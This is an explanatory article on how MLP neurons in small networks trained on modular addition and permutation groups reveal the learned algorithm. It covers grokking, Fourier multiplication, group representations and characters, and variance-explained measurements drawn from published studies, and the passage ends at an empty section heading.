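# How MLP neurons show which algorithm a network has learned during training

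## The task, the networks and the algorithm they may learn

Mechanistic interpretability examines a trained neural network's weights and internal activity to work out how it reaches its answers. Many of the field's firmest findings come from very small networks that learn arithmetic. A network that adds numbers on a clock face is small enough for a researcher to inspect every unit, and mathematicians have long understood the task well enough that any proposed account of the network's procedure can be checked against exact mathematics. Since 2023 researchers have used such networks to find out which algorithm training produces, when it appears, and how to tell it from another algorithm that gives the same answers.

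### Modular addition and group composition

Modular addition is ordinary addition followed by taking a remainder. For example, 3 + 6 modulo 7 is 2, because dividing 9 by 7 leaves a remainder of 2. Hours on a clock add the same way, modulo 12. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must pick c = a + b mod p from p possible answers. Each number enters as an arbitrary symbol rather than as digits, so nothing in the input shows that 4 is next to 5. The task amounts to filling in the blanks of a p-by-p table from a sample of its entries. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) compared this to a sudoku.

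The numbers 0 to p − 1 with this addition form a group, the cyclic group Cp. A group is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into a third. The rule must be associative, one element (the identity, written e) must leave every element it is combined with unchanged, and every element must have an inverse that undoes it. The order of combination may matter. For example, the 120 permutations of five objects form the group S5, where combining two permutations means applying one after the other, and swapping their order usually changes the result. The combination of a and b is written ab, and group composition is the task of predicting ab from a and b. Modular addition is the case where the group is cyclic.

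### Two small networks

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture used in language models. Its input is a sequence of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. The network replaces each symbol with its embedding, a learned vector of 128 numbers, and adds a second learned vector that marks the symbol's position. An attention layer with four heads then carries information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that depend on the inputs. The result goes into a feed-forward layer, or MLP (multilayer perceptron), of 512 hidden units, called MLP neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, an operation called ReLU. This output is the neuron's activation. Two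 further matrices turn the 512 activations into 113 scores, called logits, one for each possible answer. The network's answer is the one with the highest logit.

The step from the activations to the logits is linear, so the last two matrices multiply into a single 113 × 512 table of weights, the neuron-logit map. Each column shows how much one neuron's activity raises or lowers the logit of every possible answer. The map leaves out the transformer's skip connection, which carries the attention layer's output past the MLP and straight to the logits. When Nanda and colleagues set that path to zero, accuracy did not change, though the loss (the penalty for wrong or low-confidence answers, which training reduces) rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 9.1 × 10⁻⁷. Because both values are so small, they treat the path as negligible.

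Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, used a simpler network with one hidden layer and no attention. The first and second inputs have separate embeddings of 256 numbers each, since order matters in most groups. The two vectors are concatenated and fed into a layer of 128 neurons. There is no nonlinearity between the embeddings and the neurons' input weights, so they can be merged. Each neuron then has a number u(a) for each first input a and a number v(b) for each second input b, and its activation is ReLU(u(a) + v(b)). The neuron-logit map is the output matrix.

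Chughtai and colleagues justify dropping attention partly by saying that it had proved irrelevant in the earlier work. That claim is too strong for the transformer itself. Nanda and colleagues found that zeroing its attention heads raises the loss to 24.3, compared with about 4.7 for uniform guessing. Attention is the only way a and b can reach the equals sign in the transformer, but a network that receives both inputs in one vector does not need it.

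The main training runs had these settings:

| | Modular addition | Permutations |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Nanda and colleagues | Chughtai and colleagues |
| Group | C113 (p = 113) | S5 (120 elements) |
| Network | one-layer transformer | one hidden layer, no attention |
| MLP neurons | 512 | 128 |
| Training data | 30% of 12,769 pairs | 40% of 14,400 pairs |
| Length | 40,000 epochs | 250,000 epochs |

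Both runs used every training pair at every step, so an epoch was a single update. Both used the AdamW optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each update, which penalises solutions that need large weights. The pairs left out of training served as the test set.

### Grokking

Networks with these settings fit their training pairs early, perform badly on unseen pairs for a long time, and then abruptly improve. This late, sudden improvement is called grokking. Power and colleagues first reported it in small transformers. In their best-known example, division modulo 97 with half the table used for training, accuracy on the training pairs was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but accuracy on the other pairs took nearly a million steps to reach that level. Nanda and colleagues' transformer shows the same abrupt improvement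 after about 10,000 epochs.

Accuracy curves cannot explain the jump. Throughout the plateau, training accuracy is perfect and test accuracy is poor, which is consistent with a solution that appears all at once or one that develops unseen over thousands of epochs. To tell these apart, researchers had to look at the weights. Power and colleagues had already found a hint of structure there when they plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and the numbers formed a ring. Nanda and colleagues later reverse-engineered a trained network and used the result to build measures that change smoothly before the jump. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still treats grokking as the setting where this approach has been demonstrated most fully.

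In *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) trained 20 networks on addition modulo 31 and examined a stretch of training that they had fixed in advance. During that stretch, the training loss varied by less than 8% and the networks got every training pair right, yet their accuracy on unseen pairs rose from zero to above 90%. This shows that networks can learn to generalize while the training loss stays nearly flat. It is weaker evidence about ordinary AdamW runs, because the update rule in these experiments takes steps of fixed length however flat the loss becomes.

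Whether grokking occurs also depends on the training settings. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand networks on a simple parity task. With too little weight decay the networks never generalised, and with a larger amount training and test loss fell together. Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026), in *To Grok Grokking*, proved that delayed generalisation occurs even in ridge regression, a linear model with no hidden neurons to learn features, and that tuning can lengthen or remove the delay. A late jump in accuracy is therefore a good reason to examine a network's internals, but it is not evidence that the network has learned any particular algorithm.

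### Addition as rotation

The numbers 0 to p − 1 can be spaced evenly around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/p. Adding two numbers modulo p then means adding their angles, because a full turn returns to the same point. Consecutive numbers can also be placed k positions apart. At this frequency k, the number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p, and has coordinates cos(wa) and sin(wa). When p is prime, each frequency from 1 to p − 1 uses all p positions, in a different order. Frequencies k and p − k give mirror-image arrangements, so there are 56 distinct frequencies when p = 113.

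Nanda and colleagues concluded that their transformer adds by rotation, with a procedure they call Fourier multiplication:

1. The embedding turns a and b into cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb), for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine these into the coordinates of the summed angle: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
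3. For every candidate answer c, the neuron-logit map computes cos(w(a+b−c)) = cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc). Since cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants for a given c, a weighted sum is enough.
4. The same map adds up these cosines over all the frequencies in use.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 at angle zero, so the score at every frequency is highest when c = a + b mod p.

For 3 + 6 mod 7 at frequency 1, w is 360/7, or about 51.4 degrees. The coordinates of 3 are (−0.901, 0.434) and those of 6 are (0.623, −0.782). Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.901)(0.623) − (0.434)(−0.782) = −0.223 and a sine of (0.434)(0.623) + (−0.901)(−0.782) = 0.975, which are the coordinates of 2. In step 3, the candidate c = 2 scores (−0.223)² + (0.975)² = 1. Its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62, 0 and 4 score −0.22, and 5 and 6, on the far side of the circle, score −0.90.

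Step 2 is the difficult one because it requires products, and the neurons only add and clip. In the transformer, attention computes some of these products. It multiplies the vectors it carries by proportions that depend on the input, and two of the four heads produce products of sines and cosines at a single frequency. A network without attention has to compute all the products with its neurons. How it can do this is easiest to see with a neuron that squares its input instead of applying a ReLU. Suppose the input is cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a shift specific to that neuron. The square contains 2cos(wa + φ)cos(wb + φ), which equals cos(w(a+b) + 2φ) + cos(w(a−b)). The first term is the one the algorithm needs, with its shift doubled.

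If several such neurons have evenly spread shifts and each feeds the answer c with weight cos(wc + 2φ), most of the unwanted terms cancel. Pearce and colleagues show that five squaring neurons leave logits proportional to cos²(w(a−b)/2) × cos(w(a+b−c)), which always peak at the right c. They also show that five ReLU neurons trained on a ready-made circle of 67 numbers reach perfect accuracy. The doubled shift also occurs in networks that nobody constructed by hand. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found it across the 512 ReLU neurons of a network trained on addition modulo 23.

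### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle, a single frequency always gives the right answer the highest score, but the margin can be very small. For p = 113, frequency 14 gives the right answer a score of 1 and an answer eight places away 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one step short of a full turn. Every frequency has such near-ties, but they fall in different places. Frequency 35 gives the same wrong answer −0.990, so adding the two waves puts it far below the right one. An answer 16 places away scores high on both frequencies, at 0.994 and 0.962, but frequency 52 gives it −0.65.

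Nanda and colleagues' transformer uses five key frequencies to produce its answers: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If they are weighted equally, the right answer scores 5, the answer eight places off scores about 1.4, and the one 16 places off about 2.6. A network could also widen a narrow margin by scaling up its weights, but weight decay penalizes large weights. The squaring construction gives another reason to use several frequencies. Its factor cos²(w(a−b)/2) is close to zero when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, and which pairs do so depends on the frequency.

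McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) show in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that if a network draws its frequencies at random, a number that grows with the logarithm of the modulus n is enough for the right answer to score clearly above the others. For n = 113, their bound gives six frequencies for a 50% chance that the right answer leads every other by a fifth of the maximum score. In their experiments, the number of frequencies grew logarithmically only in networks with trainable embeddings or more than one hidden layer. Networks with a single hidden layer and no trainable embedding learned every available frequency. McCracken and colleagues can produce either result at will, but say they do not know what causes the difference.

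### Representations and characters

Rotations are enough for clock arithmetic, but permutations require a more general object called a representation. A representation ρ assigns a square matrix ρ(a) to every element a of a group so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements: ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). (Machine-learning papers also use the word loosely for any internal encoding, but here it always has the mathematical sense.) For example, each frequency gives a representation that sends the number a to the 2 × 2 matrix for rotation by the angle wa, with rows (cos wa, −sin wa) and (sin wa, cos wa). Multiplying two of these matrices adds their angles, which matches adding the numbers.

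The sign of a permutation is a smaller example. Any permutation can be made by swapping two objects at a time. The number of swaps can vary, but for a given permutation it is always even or always odd. The sign is +1 if the number is even and −1 if it is odd. Swapping the first two objects has sign −1, and so does swapping the third and fourth. Doing both takes two swaps, so the sign is +1, the product of the two signs. Signs multiply this way for any two permutations, so the sign is a representation by 1 × 1 matrices. Mathematicians call a representation faithful when it gives every element a different matrix. The sign is not faithful, since 60 of the 120 elements of S5 have sign +1 and the other 60 have sign −1.

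Some representations contain smaller ones. For example, each permutation of five objects can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix that shuffles five coordinates, and all these matrices leave the vector (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. Removing that direction leaves the four-dimensional standard representation, which contains nothing smaller. A representation is irreducible when its matrices do not all map the same smaller, nonzero subspace into itself. Every representation of a finite group splits into irreducible ones, and each group has only finitely many of these. S5 has seven, of dimensions 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. One of them, the trivial representation, sends every element to 1, so it is useless for computing. For addition modulo an odd number p, the irreducible representations are the trivial one and one for each frequency. A single complex number can replace each rotation matrix. *Sequential Group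 Composition* (2026) writes this number as e^(2πigk/p) for the element g, and the frequencies k and p − k then count separately.

The character of a representation, written χ, is the trace of its matrix, or the sum of the diagonal entries. For a rotation by θ, the character is 2cos θ, which is largest when θ is zero. In any finite group, the character is likewise largest at the identity. Multiplying an element by itself enough times gives the identity, so the eigenvalues of its matrix are complex numbers of length 1. The trace of a d × d matrix is the sum of its eigenvalues, so it can reach d only if every eigenvalue equals 1, which makes the matrix the identity matrix. A character can therefore be used to detect the identity element, and the general algorithm relies on this.

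### The same steps for any group

Chughtai and colleagues proposed that networks compose elements of any finite group in three steps. The network embeds a and b as the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b), then multiplies them to get ρ(ab). Finally, it scores each candidate answer c by computing the trace of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), which is the character of abc⁻¹. The character is largest at the identity, and abc⁻¹ is the identity exactly when c = ab, so the right answer gets the highest score. If ρ is faithful, no other answer ties with it.

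Fourier multiplication is this procedure for the cyclic group. Up to sign, the entries of ρ(a) are cos(wa) and sin(wa), the same values that are in the transformer's embedding. Writing out the entries of the matrix product ρ(a)ρ(b) gives the two trigonometric identities in step 2. In modular addition the inverse of c is −c, so abc⁻¹ becomes a + b − c, and its character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), twice the score from step 3. In the worked example, the candidate c = 2 gives a character of 2 because 3 + 6 − 2 = 7 is a full turn. The sum over frequencies becomes a sum of characters over several irreducible representations, and those that a trained network uses are called its key representations.

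The sign representation is unfaithful, so it can narrow down the answer but not identify it. Its character is +1 for the 60 candidates with the right sign and −1 for the other 60. It is easy to compute. If s and t are the signs of a and b, then ReLU(s+t) + ReLU(−s−t) − ReLU(s−t) − ReLU(t−s) equals 2st, and each of the four neurons responds to just one combination of signs. Chughtai and colleagues had no such explicit circuit for the 4 × 4 matrices of the standard representation, but they expected ReLUs to do something similar. Later researchers reached different conclusions about what permutation networks compute, and there are also competing explanations for modular addition.

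### What the algorithm predicts

Each stage of the algorithm leaves a detectable trace. The embeddings should consist of the entries of ρ(a) and ρ(b) for a few representations and little else. In modular addition, a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into its frequencies, should therefore show a few large components and almost nothing at other frequencies. In general, a d-dimensional representation fills at most d² dimensions. A network on S5 that used only the sign and standard representations would need 1 + 16 = 17 of the 120 available dimensions.

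The algorithm's most demanding prediction is about the MLP neurons. Many algorithms could start from embeddings that contain ρ(a) and ρ(b), but multiplying the two matrices distinguishes this one. The MLP activations must therefore contain ρ(ab) terms, which depend on a and b through their product. They may also contain ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms as by-products of imperfect multiplication, but the logits should not depend on those.

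The algorithm requires only that the layer as a whole carries ρ(ab), so it would work equally well if every neuron mixed several representations. Each neuron's specialisation in one representation comes from training, and theory now accounts for it in a simplified case. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* that in a network with squaring neurons, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate) with probability one. Their network was trained on every pair, so the proof does not cover the runs in which grokking occurs.

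The logits should be a weighted sum of the characters of abc⁻¹. For modular addition, this means each logit should depend only on a + b − c, so raising a and c by one together should leave it unchanged. One can check this from the network's inputs and outputs alone. The neuron-logit map should contain the entries of ρ(c⁻¹) for the same key representations that appear in the embeddings and the neurons, with two dimensions for each frequency. Deleting the ρ(ab) terms of those representations from the activations should ruin the network's performance, while deleting everything else should not harm it.

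## Measuring which representation a neuron carries

If a network composes elements by multiplying matrices, the entries of ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) should account for most of the activity of its MLP neurons. Nanda et al. and Chughtai et al. tested this with the same basic calculation, which compares a neuron's activations with the functions that a candidate representation predicts and expresses the match as a percentage.

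### The procedure

1. Run the network on every input pair and record each neuron's activation. For C113 this gives 12,769 numbers per neuron, which form a 113 × 113 grid with a along one side and b along the other.
2. Subtract the neuron's mean activation from each of its numbers.
3. For each candidate representation, project the result onto the functions that the candidate predicts. In other words, find the weighted sum of those functions that comes closest to the neuron's activity.
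4. Divide the variance of that weighted sum by the variance of the neuron. The result is the fraction of variance explained.
5. Assign the neuron to the candidate with the highest fraction. The neurons that share a representation form a neuron cluster.

Step 3 is easy when the functions are orthogonal, meaning that the product of any two of them averages to zero over all pairs. Each function's contribution can then be worked out separately, and the contributions add up. Let f(a, b) be the neuron's activation after its mean has gone, and let ⟨ ⟩ stand for the average over all pairs. If the functions φ₁, φ₂ and so on are orthogonal and each has ⟨φ²⟩ = 1, then

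fraction explained = (⟨fφ₁⟩² + ⟨fφ₂⟩² + …) / ⟨f²⟩.

The functions are exactly orthogonal only over the whole table. On a 30% sample of pairs they overlap slightly, so the calculation uses both the training and test pairs.

### The Fourier version for modular addition

Each frequency k, with w = 2πk/p, predicts eight functions. Four depend on one input: cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). The other four are the products of a function of a with a function of b. Over all pairs the squares of the first four average ½ and the squares of the products average ¼, which gives the weights in this formula:

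F(k) = { 2[⟨f cos wa⟩² + ⟨f sin wa⟩² + ⟨f cos wb⟩² + ⟨f sin wb⟩²] + 4[⟨f cos wa cos wb⟩² + ⟨f cos wa sin wb⟩² + ⟨f sin wa cos wb⟩² + ⟨f sin wa sin wb⟩²] } / ⟨f²⟩.

Descriptions of the method often mention nine terms. The ninth is the constant function, which contributes nothing once the mean is gone.

The four products can be regrouped into two functions of the sum, cos(w(a+b)) and sin(w(a+b)), and two of the difference, cos(w(a−b)) and sin(w(a−b)). The functions of the sum are the ρ(ab) terms, and their part of the total is

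2[⟨f cos w(a+b)⟩² + ⟨f sin w(a+b)⟩²] / ⟨f²⟩.

*Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024) provides working code for this calculation and applies it to Nanda and colleagues' saved network. The code tests frequencies 1 to 55 but leaves out 56. Its denominator includes only terms in which a and b have the same frequency, so the fractions come out slightly high. Neither shortcut matters much here, because frequency 56 is not one of that network's key frequencies, and for the idealised neuron worked out below, the mixed-frequency terms account for well under 1% of the variance.

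### The version for any finite group

For a general group, Chughtai and colleagues replace the sines and cosines with the entries of the representation's matrices. They flatten each d × d matrix ρ(ab) into a row of d² numbers and stack the rows for all n² pairs (a, b) of the group's n elements. For the standard representation of S5, this gives a table with 14,400 rows and 16 columns, and each column is one function of a and b.

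These columns may overlap. Whether they do depends on the coordinates chosen for the matrices, and Chughtai and colleagues mostly used matrices with entries 0, 1 and −1, which are easy to read but not orthogonal in general. They therefore apply a QR decomposition, a standard routine that finds perpendicular columns of length 1 spanning the same space. If Q is the table of new columns and f is the neuron's centred activity written as a single column, then

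fraction explained = ‖Qᵀf‖² / ‖f‖²,

where ‖ ‖² means the sum of squares. A change of coordinates alters the entries of ρ but not the space they span, so the answer does not depend on that choice. For a rotation matrix, the four entries contain only two distinct functions, a cosine and a sine, so Q has two columns instead of four.

The same steps with ρ(a) or ρ(b) in place of ρ(ab) give the fractions that depend on one input. All three fractions can be added because the ρ(ab) functions are orthogonal to every function of a alone and every function of b alone. With a held fixed, ab runs through the whole group as b does, and the entries of any nontrivial irreducible representation average to zero over the group. The same argument applies with b held fixed.

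An embedding has one row per element instead of one per pair, so its table for ρ has n rows. If W is the embedding matrix, the fraction is ‖QᵀW‖² / ‖W‖².

The Fourier and general versions can give different numbers because, at a given frequency, only the Fourier version counts functions of the difference a − b as explained. The general version has only ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) terms, so it leaves those functions in the residual. The two versions would be equivalent for neurons whose products combine into the sum alone, but a single ReLU neuron fed by two cosines does not meet that condition, as the second worked example shows. Chughtai and colleagues argue for equivalence on the grounds that the coefficients in Nanda and colleagues' neurons make two of the nine terms redundant.

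### Centring and chance baselines

A ReLU neuron never has a negative activation, so its mean activation is positive unless it is always off. The mean carries no information about a or b, but it can make up most of the squared size of the activations. Without centring, the nine-term Fourier version would count the mean as explained by every frequency. For example, if a neuron's activation varies randomly by about 1 around a mean of 10, every frequency would appear to explain about 99% of the squared size.

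Some agreement also arises by chance. A column of random numbers spreads its squared length evenly over all n dimensions on average, so a representation that fills d² of them explains about d²/|G| of a random embedding, where |G| is the number of elements in the group. For S5 this chance baseline varies a great deal:

| Representation of S5 | Dimension d | Chance baseline d²/120 |
|---|---|---|
| sign | 1 | 0.8% |
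| standard, and standard times sign | 4 | 13.3% each |
| the two five-dimensional ones | 5 | 20.8% each |
| the six-dimensional one | 6 | 30.0% |

In an untrained network, the six-dimensional representation is likely to score highest because it has the most functions. The baseline also matters for interpreting the trained network, where the sign representation explains 6.95% of each input embedding and the standard representation explains 93.0%. The sign representation's share is about eight times what chance would give.

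Every frequency in modular addition has the same number of functions, so none has an advantage by chance. Each explains 2/113, or 1.8%, of a random embedding column on average, but the best of the 56 frequencies explains about 8%. Step 5 will assign even a random neuron to some frequency, so the assignment means little unless the neuron's best frequency explains far more than 8%.

For the ρ(ab) terms in the neurons, chance agreement is very small, because the standard representation supplies only 16 functions out of 14,400 dimensions, or about 0.1%. The ρ(a) and ρ(b) terms need more caution, because an untrained neuron already responds to each input separately, and the standard representation will explain about 13% of that response by chance.

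### A neuron that combines signs

The simplest case can be solved exactly. Let s and t be the signs of the permutations a and b, each +1 or −1. ReLU(s + t) is 2 when both signs are +1 and 0 otherwise, so

ReLU(s + t) = ½(1 + s + t + st).

The mean is ½, and subtracting it leaves ½s + ½t + ½st. These three terms are orthogonal and each has variance ¼, so each accounts for one third of the total of ¾. The product st is the sign of ab, so ½st is the ρ(ab) term. Without centring, the constant and the other three terms would each account for a quarter of the total. The other three combinations of signs give the same shares. For example, ReLU(s − t) equals ½(1 + s − t − st).

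Chughtai and colleagues found seven sign neurons in their main S5 network, and the three measured fractions were 33.3% each. Up to a positive scale factor, two of the neurons compute ReLU(s + t), two compute ReLU(−s − t), two compute ReLU(s − t), and one computes ReLU(t − s). The paper's formula for combining them adds one neuron of each kind, but that sum is 2 for every pair of signs, so the formula must be wrong. The network's output weights actually subtract the ReLU(s − t) and ReLU(t − s) neurons, as the four-neuron circuit for st requires. In other runs, they often found exactly four sign neurons.

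### A neuron at one frequency

For modular addition, a neuron that receives one cosine from each of the inputs a and b has activation ReLU(cos u + cos v). Here u = wa + φ and v = wb + ψ are the phases of a and b, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. The following calculation predicts the neuron's fractions without using a trained network.

Any number x satisfies ReLU(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, so half of the input passes through unchanged. The products have to come from the absolute value. Since cos u + cos v = 2cos((u+v)/2)cos((u−v)/2),

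ReLU(cos u + cos v) = ½cos u + ½cos v + |cos((u+v)/2)| × |cos((u−v)/2)|.

The Fourier series of |cos(x/2)| begins 2/π + (4/3π)cos x, followed by smaller terms in cos 2x, cos 3x and so on. Multiplying the two series gives

4/π² + (8/3π²)[cos(u+v) + cos(u−v)] + smaller terms.

A cosine of amplitude A has variance A²/2, so the terms ½cos u and ½cos v contribute 0.125 each, and the terms in u + v and u − v contribute 0.0365 each. The average of (cos u + cos v)² is 1, and by symmetry half of that comes from inputs where cos u + cos v is positive, so the mean square of the activation is ½. Subtracting the square of the mean, (4/π²)², leaves a total variance of 0.336. The fractions of variance are then 37.2% for each input, 10.9% each for the sum and the difference, and 3.8% for everything else. This calculation assumes that u and v are continuous, which is a very good approximation when p = 113.

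The table sets both calculations beside the measurements from Chughtai and colleagues' S5 network, which has 7 sign neurons, 119 standard neurons and 2 neurons that never activate:

| Neurons | ρ(a) | ρ(b) | ρ(ab) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign neuron, calculated | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0% |
| 7 sign neurons, measured | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.0% |
| Cosine neuron, calculated | 37.2% | 37.2% | 10.9% | 14.7% |
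| 119 standard neurons, measured | 39.6% | 37.1% | 11.3% | 12.1% |

The last two rows agree closely, but the cosine calculation is for a cyclic group and gives no direct prediction for permutations. Part of the resemblance comes from ReLU, which always passes half its input through, so the two single-input terms take a large share for almost any group. Their share is 74% for two cosines, 73% if the neuron's total input follows a bell curve, and 77% as measured in the standard neurons. These terms mainly confirm that the embeddings contain ρ, which can be checked in the embeddings directly, so the evidence for multiplication has to come from the 11%.

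Chughtai and colleagues suspected that the 12% residual was a by-product of using a single ReLU layer to multiply. The cosine neuron's residual certainly is. The calculation shows that 10.9 of its 14.7 points come from the difference u − v, and most of the rest from waves at twice the neuron's frequency.

Those doubled waves may also explain a discrepancy in the C113 networks without attention. The cosine calculation predicts that ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) together explain 85% of the activity, but the measured average is 90%. The measurement includes all of a network's key frequencies at once, and some are doubles of others. In one run, the key frequencies were 7, 22, 25, 24, 36, 30, 14, 41, 44, 48 and 50. The last five are double 7, 36, 22, 24 and 25 (doubling 36 gives 72, which is equivalent to 41 because 72 + 41 = 113). Counting the doubled waves raises the prediction to 88%, closer to the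 89.95% measured in that run.

A neuron that squares its input would divide the variance quite differently. In the expansion of (cos u + cos v)², the sum u + v accounts for 40% of the variance, the difference u − v for 40%, and each input at double its frequency for 10%, with none at the original frequencies. Comparing these fractions across networks with different activation functions therefore requires a calculation like this one.

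### How 11% can be enough

Although each neuron has only an 11% share, the layer as a whole can still compute ρ(ab) accurately because, as with squaring neurons, most of the unwanted terms cancel when the neuron-logit map sums many neurons with well-spread phases. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that neurons of exactly the form above are sufficient. The proof gives each neuron a prescribed frequency and two independent random shifts, φ and ψ, and sets its weight for the answer c to cos(wc + φ + ψ). On average, each neuron adds (4/(3π²))cos(w(a+b−c)), or about 0.135 times the ideal score, to the logit for c. The probability of a correct answer tends to 1 as the number of neurons grows.

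Nanda and colleagues extracted ten directions from their transformer's neuron-logit map, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency, and added up the activations of all 512 neurons along each direction. For the cosine direction at frequency 14, the largest terms were 44.6 cos(wa)cos(wb) and −43.6 sin(wa)sin(wb), which together are nearly a multiple of cos(w(a+b)). A single function of a+b explained between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance along each of the ten directions. In four more networks trained from other random starting points, the range was 92.7% to 99.3%.

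Chughtai and colleagues carried out a similar check on S5. After projecting the activations onto the ρ(ab) functions of the standard representation, they found a change of coordinates that recovered the matrices with a mean squared error below 10⁻⁸. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because after the projection onto those 16 functions, exact recovery is possible whenever the neurons cover all 16 dimensions, even if the functions make up only a small part of the original activity. The result shows that no entry of the matrix is missing, but not how strong or clean the signal is.

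### Clusters in the trained networks

In the modular-addition transformer, a single key frequency explained more than 85% of the variance of 433 of the 512 neurons, or 84.6% of them. Balcells found the same total and reported how many neurons belonged to each frequency:

| Cluster | Neurons | Loss after removing the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 14 | 44 | 0.0002 |
| Frequency 35 | 93 | 0.0005 |
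| Frequency 41 | 145 | 0.0019 |
| Frequency 42 | 87 | 0.0052 |
| Frequency 52 | 64 | 0.0244 |
| Below 85% for any frequency | 79 | 0.000001 |

Balcells used the weights that Nanda and colleagues had saved, so this confirms their calculation but does not test a second network. The last column shows the effect of removing each cluster's contribution to the logits in turn, after reducing the activations of the other frequency clusters to their own frequency's terms. With nothing removed, the original network's loss was 0.0000002. A cluster's size is a poor guide to its importance, since frequency 41 has more than twice as many neurons as frequency 52, but removing it raises the loss less than a tenth as much.

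Balcells found that each neuron's own frequency explained between 93% and 100% of its variance within the five clusters. The idealised neuron, at 96%, is near the middle of this range. The 79 remaining neurons respond to the same key frequencies but less exclusively, and they appear to be active on nearly every input. A ReLU that is always on does no clipping, so it passes on whatever mixture of frequencies it receives, which would explain why a single frequency accounts for less of these neurons' variance. They still contribute a little, since removing them raises the loss about sixfold, though it remains close to zero.

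The 85% cutoff is a convention, and passing it does not prove that a neuron multiplies. If a neuron ignores b and computes ReLU(cos u), its own frequency explains 84% of its variance, and all of that comes from ρ(a). A slightly higher bias would make the neuron clip less and raise the figure above 85%. The ρ(ab) fraction therefore has to be reported separately from the total.

Two further results support the clusters. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with their best-fitting single-frequency functions, the loss rose by only 3%, so the unexplained part of those activations has little effect on the answers. The output weights, which are not used to sort the neurons, also fall into the same clusters. The columns of the neuron-logit map for the 44 neurons at frequency 14 consist almost entirely of the sine and cosine of frequency 14. In the S5 network, the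 sign representation explains 99.9% of the output weights of the sign neurons, and the standard representation explains 93.4% of those of the standard neurons. Sorting that network's neurons by their inputs or by their outputs gives the same clusters.

### Is one representation per neuron a general rule?

A more recent study of addition modulo 23 by He and colleagues reports even cleaner specialisation. All 512 ReLU neurons had a single frequency, and together they covered all 11 available frequencies. He and colleagues measured these frequencies from the weights instead of the activations. Because the network has no attention, a Fourier transform of a neuron's input numbers u(a) and v(b) reveals its frequency without running the network on every pair. Each neuron applies the same weights to both inputs, and these weights follow a cosine curve almost perfectly, so the neuron receives two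 cosines of equal size, as the calculation above assumes. However, the network was trained on every pair, so the experiment does not show whether networks trained on a fraction of the table specialise as completely.

Neurons do not always specialise. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a single ReLU neuron that starts out active, is trained on the full table without weight decay, and becomes permanently inactive after a finite time. Its weights then stay frozen with their energy spread equally over all the frequencies. The counterexample is narrow because the network has only one neuron, which ends up inactive, but it shows a difference between the two ways of measuring. An inactive neuron's weights still have a frequency profile, but its activations have no variance, so the fraction of variance explained is zero divided by zero. For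 this reason, the two inactive neurons in the S5 network belong in a separate category.

For groups with larger matrices, the fraction explained also doesn't measure how a neuron uses its representation. The standard representation of S5 supplies 16 functions of each input, which a neuron could combine in many ways. In their proof for squaring neurons, He and colleagues show that training leads to a much simpler form, in which the 4 × 4 array of coefficients has rank one, meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. The neuron then responds to each input a only through the number xᵀρ(a)y, where x and y are fixed vectors. A neuron with rank-one coefficients and one with an arbitrary mixture can both score 100% when projected onto all 16 functions, so a researcher has to look at the coefficients themselves to tell them apart.

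### Seven groups with and without attention

Chughtai and colleagues repeated the measurement on seven groups, training four networks of each architecture for each group. Besides C113 and S5, they used C118, the cyclic group with 118 elements; D59 and D61, the rotations and reflections of regular polygons with 59 and 61 sides; S6, the 720 permutations of six objects; and A5, the 60 permutations of five objects with sign +1. The totals below combine the ρ(a), ρ(b) and ρ(ab) terms of all the key representations.

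| Group | Total, no attention | ρ(ab), no attention | Total, transformer | ρ(ab), transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C113 | 90.3% | 12.0% | 92.1% | 16.8% |
| C118 | 95.8% | 13.3% | 94.6% | 17.1% |
| D59 | 87.7% | 12.4% | 85.0% | 10.9% |
| D61 | 87.6% | 12.5% | 85.6% | 11.1% |
| S5 | 88.9% | 12.1% | 85.3% | 10.2% |
| S6 | 86.4% | 9.0% | 86.3% | 9.4% |
| A5 | 86.7% | 10.3% | 83.6% | 8.2% |

In every group, the ρ(ab) terms make up between 8% and 17% of the activity. Most values for networks without attention are close to the cosine neuron's 10.9%. The individual runs for C113 range from 11.7% to 12.5%.

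The published results list the key representations in one of the A5 transformers as explaining 101.04% of the embedding. Orthogonal projections cannot explain more than 100%, so either some of the candidate functions in that run must have overlapped or the calculation contained a numerical error.

### What attention contributes

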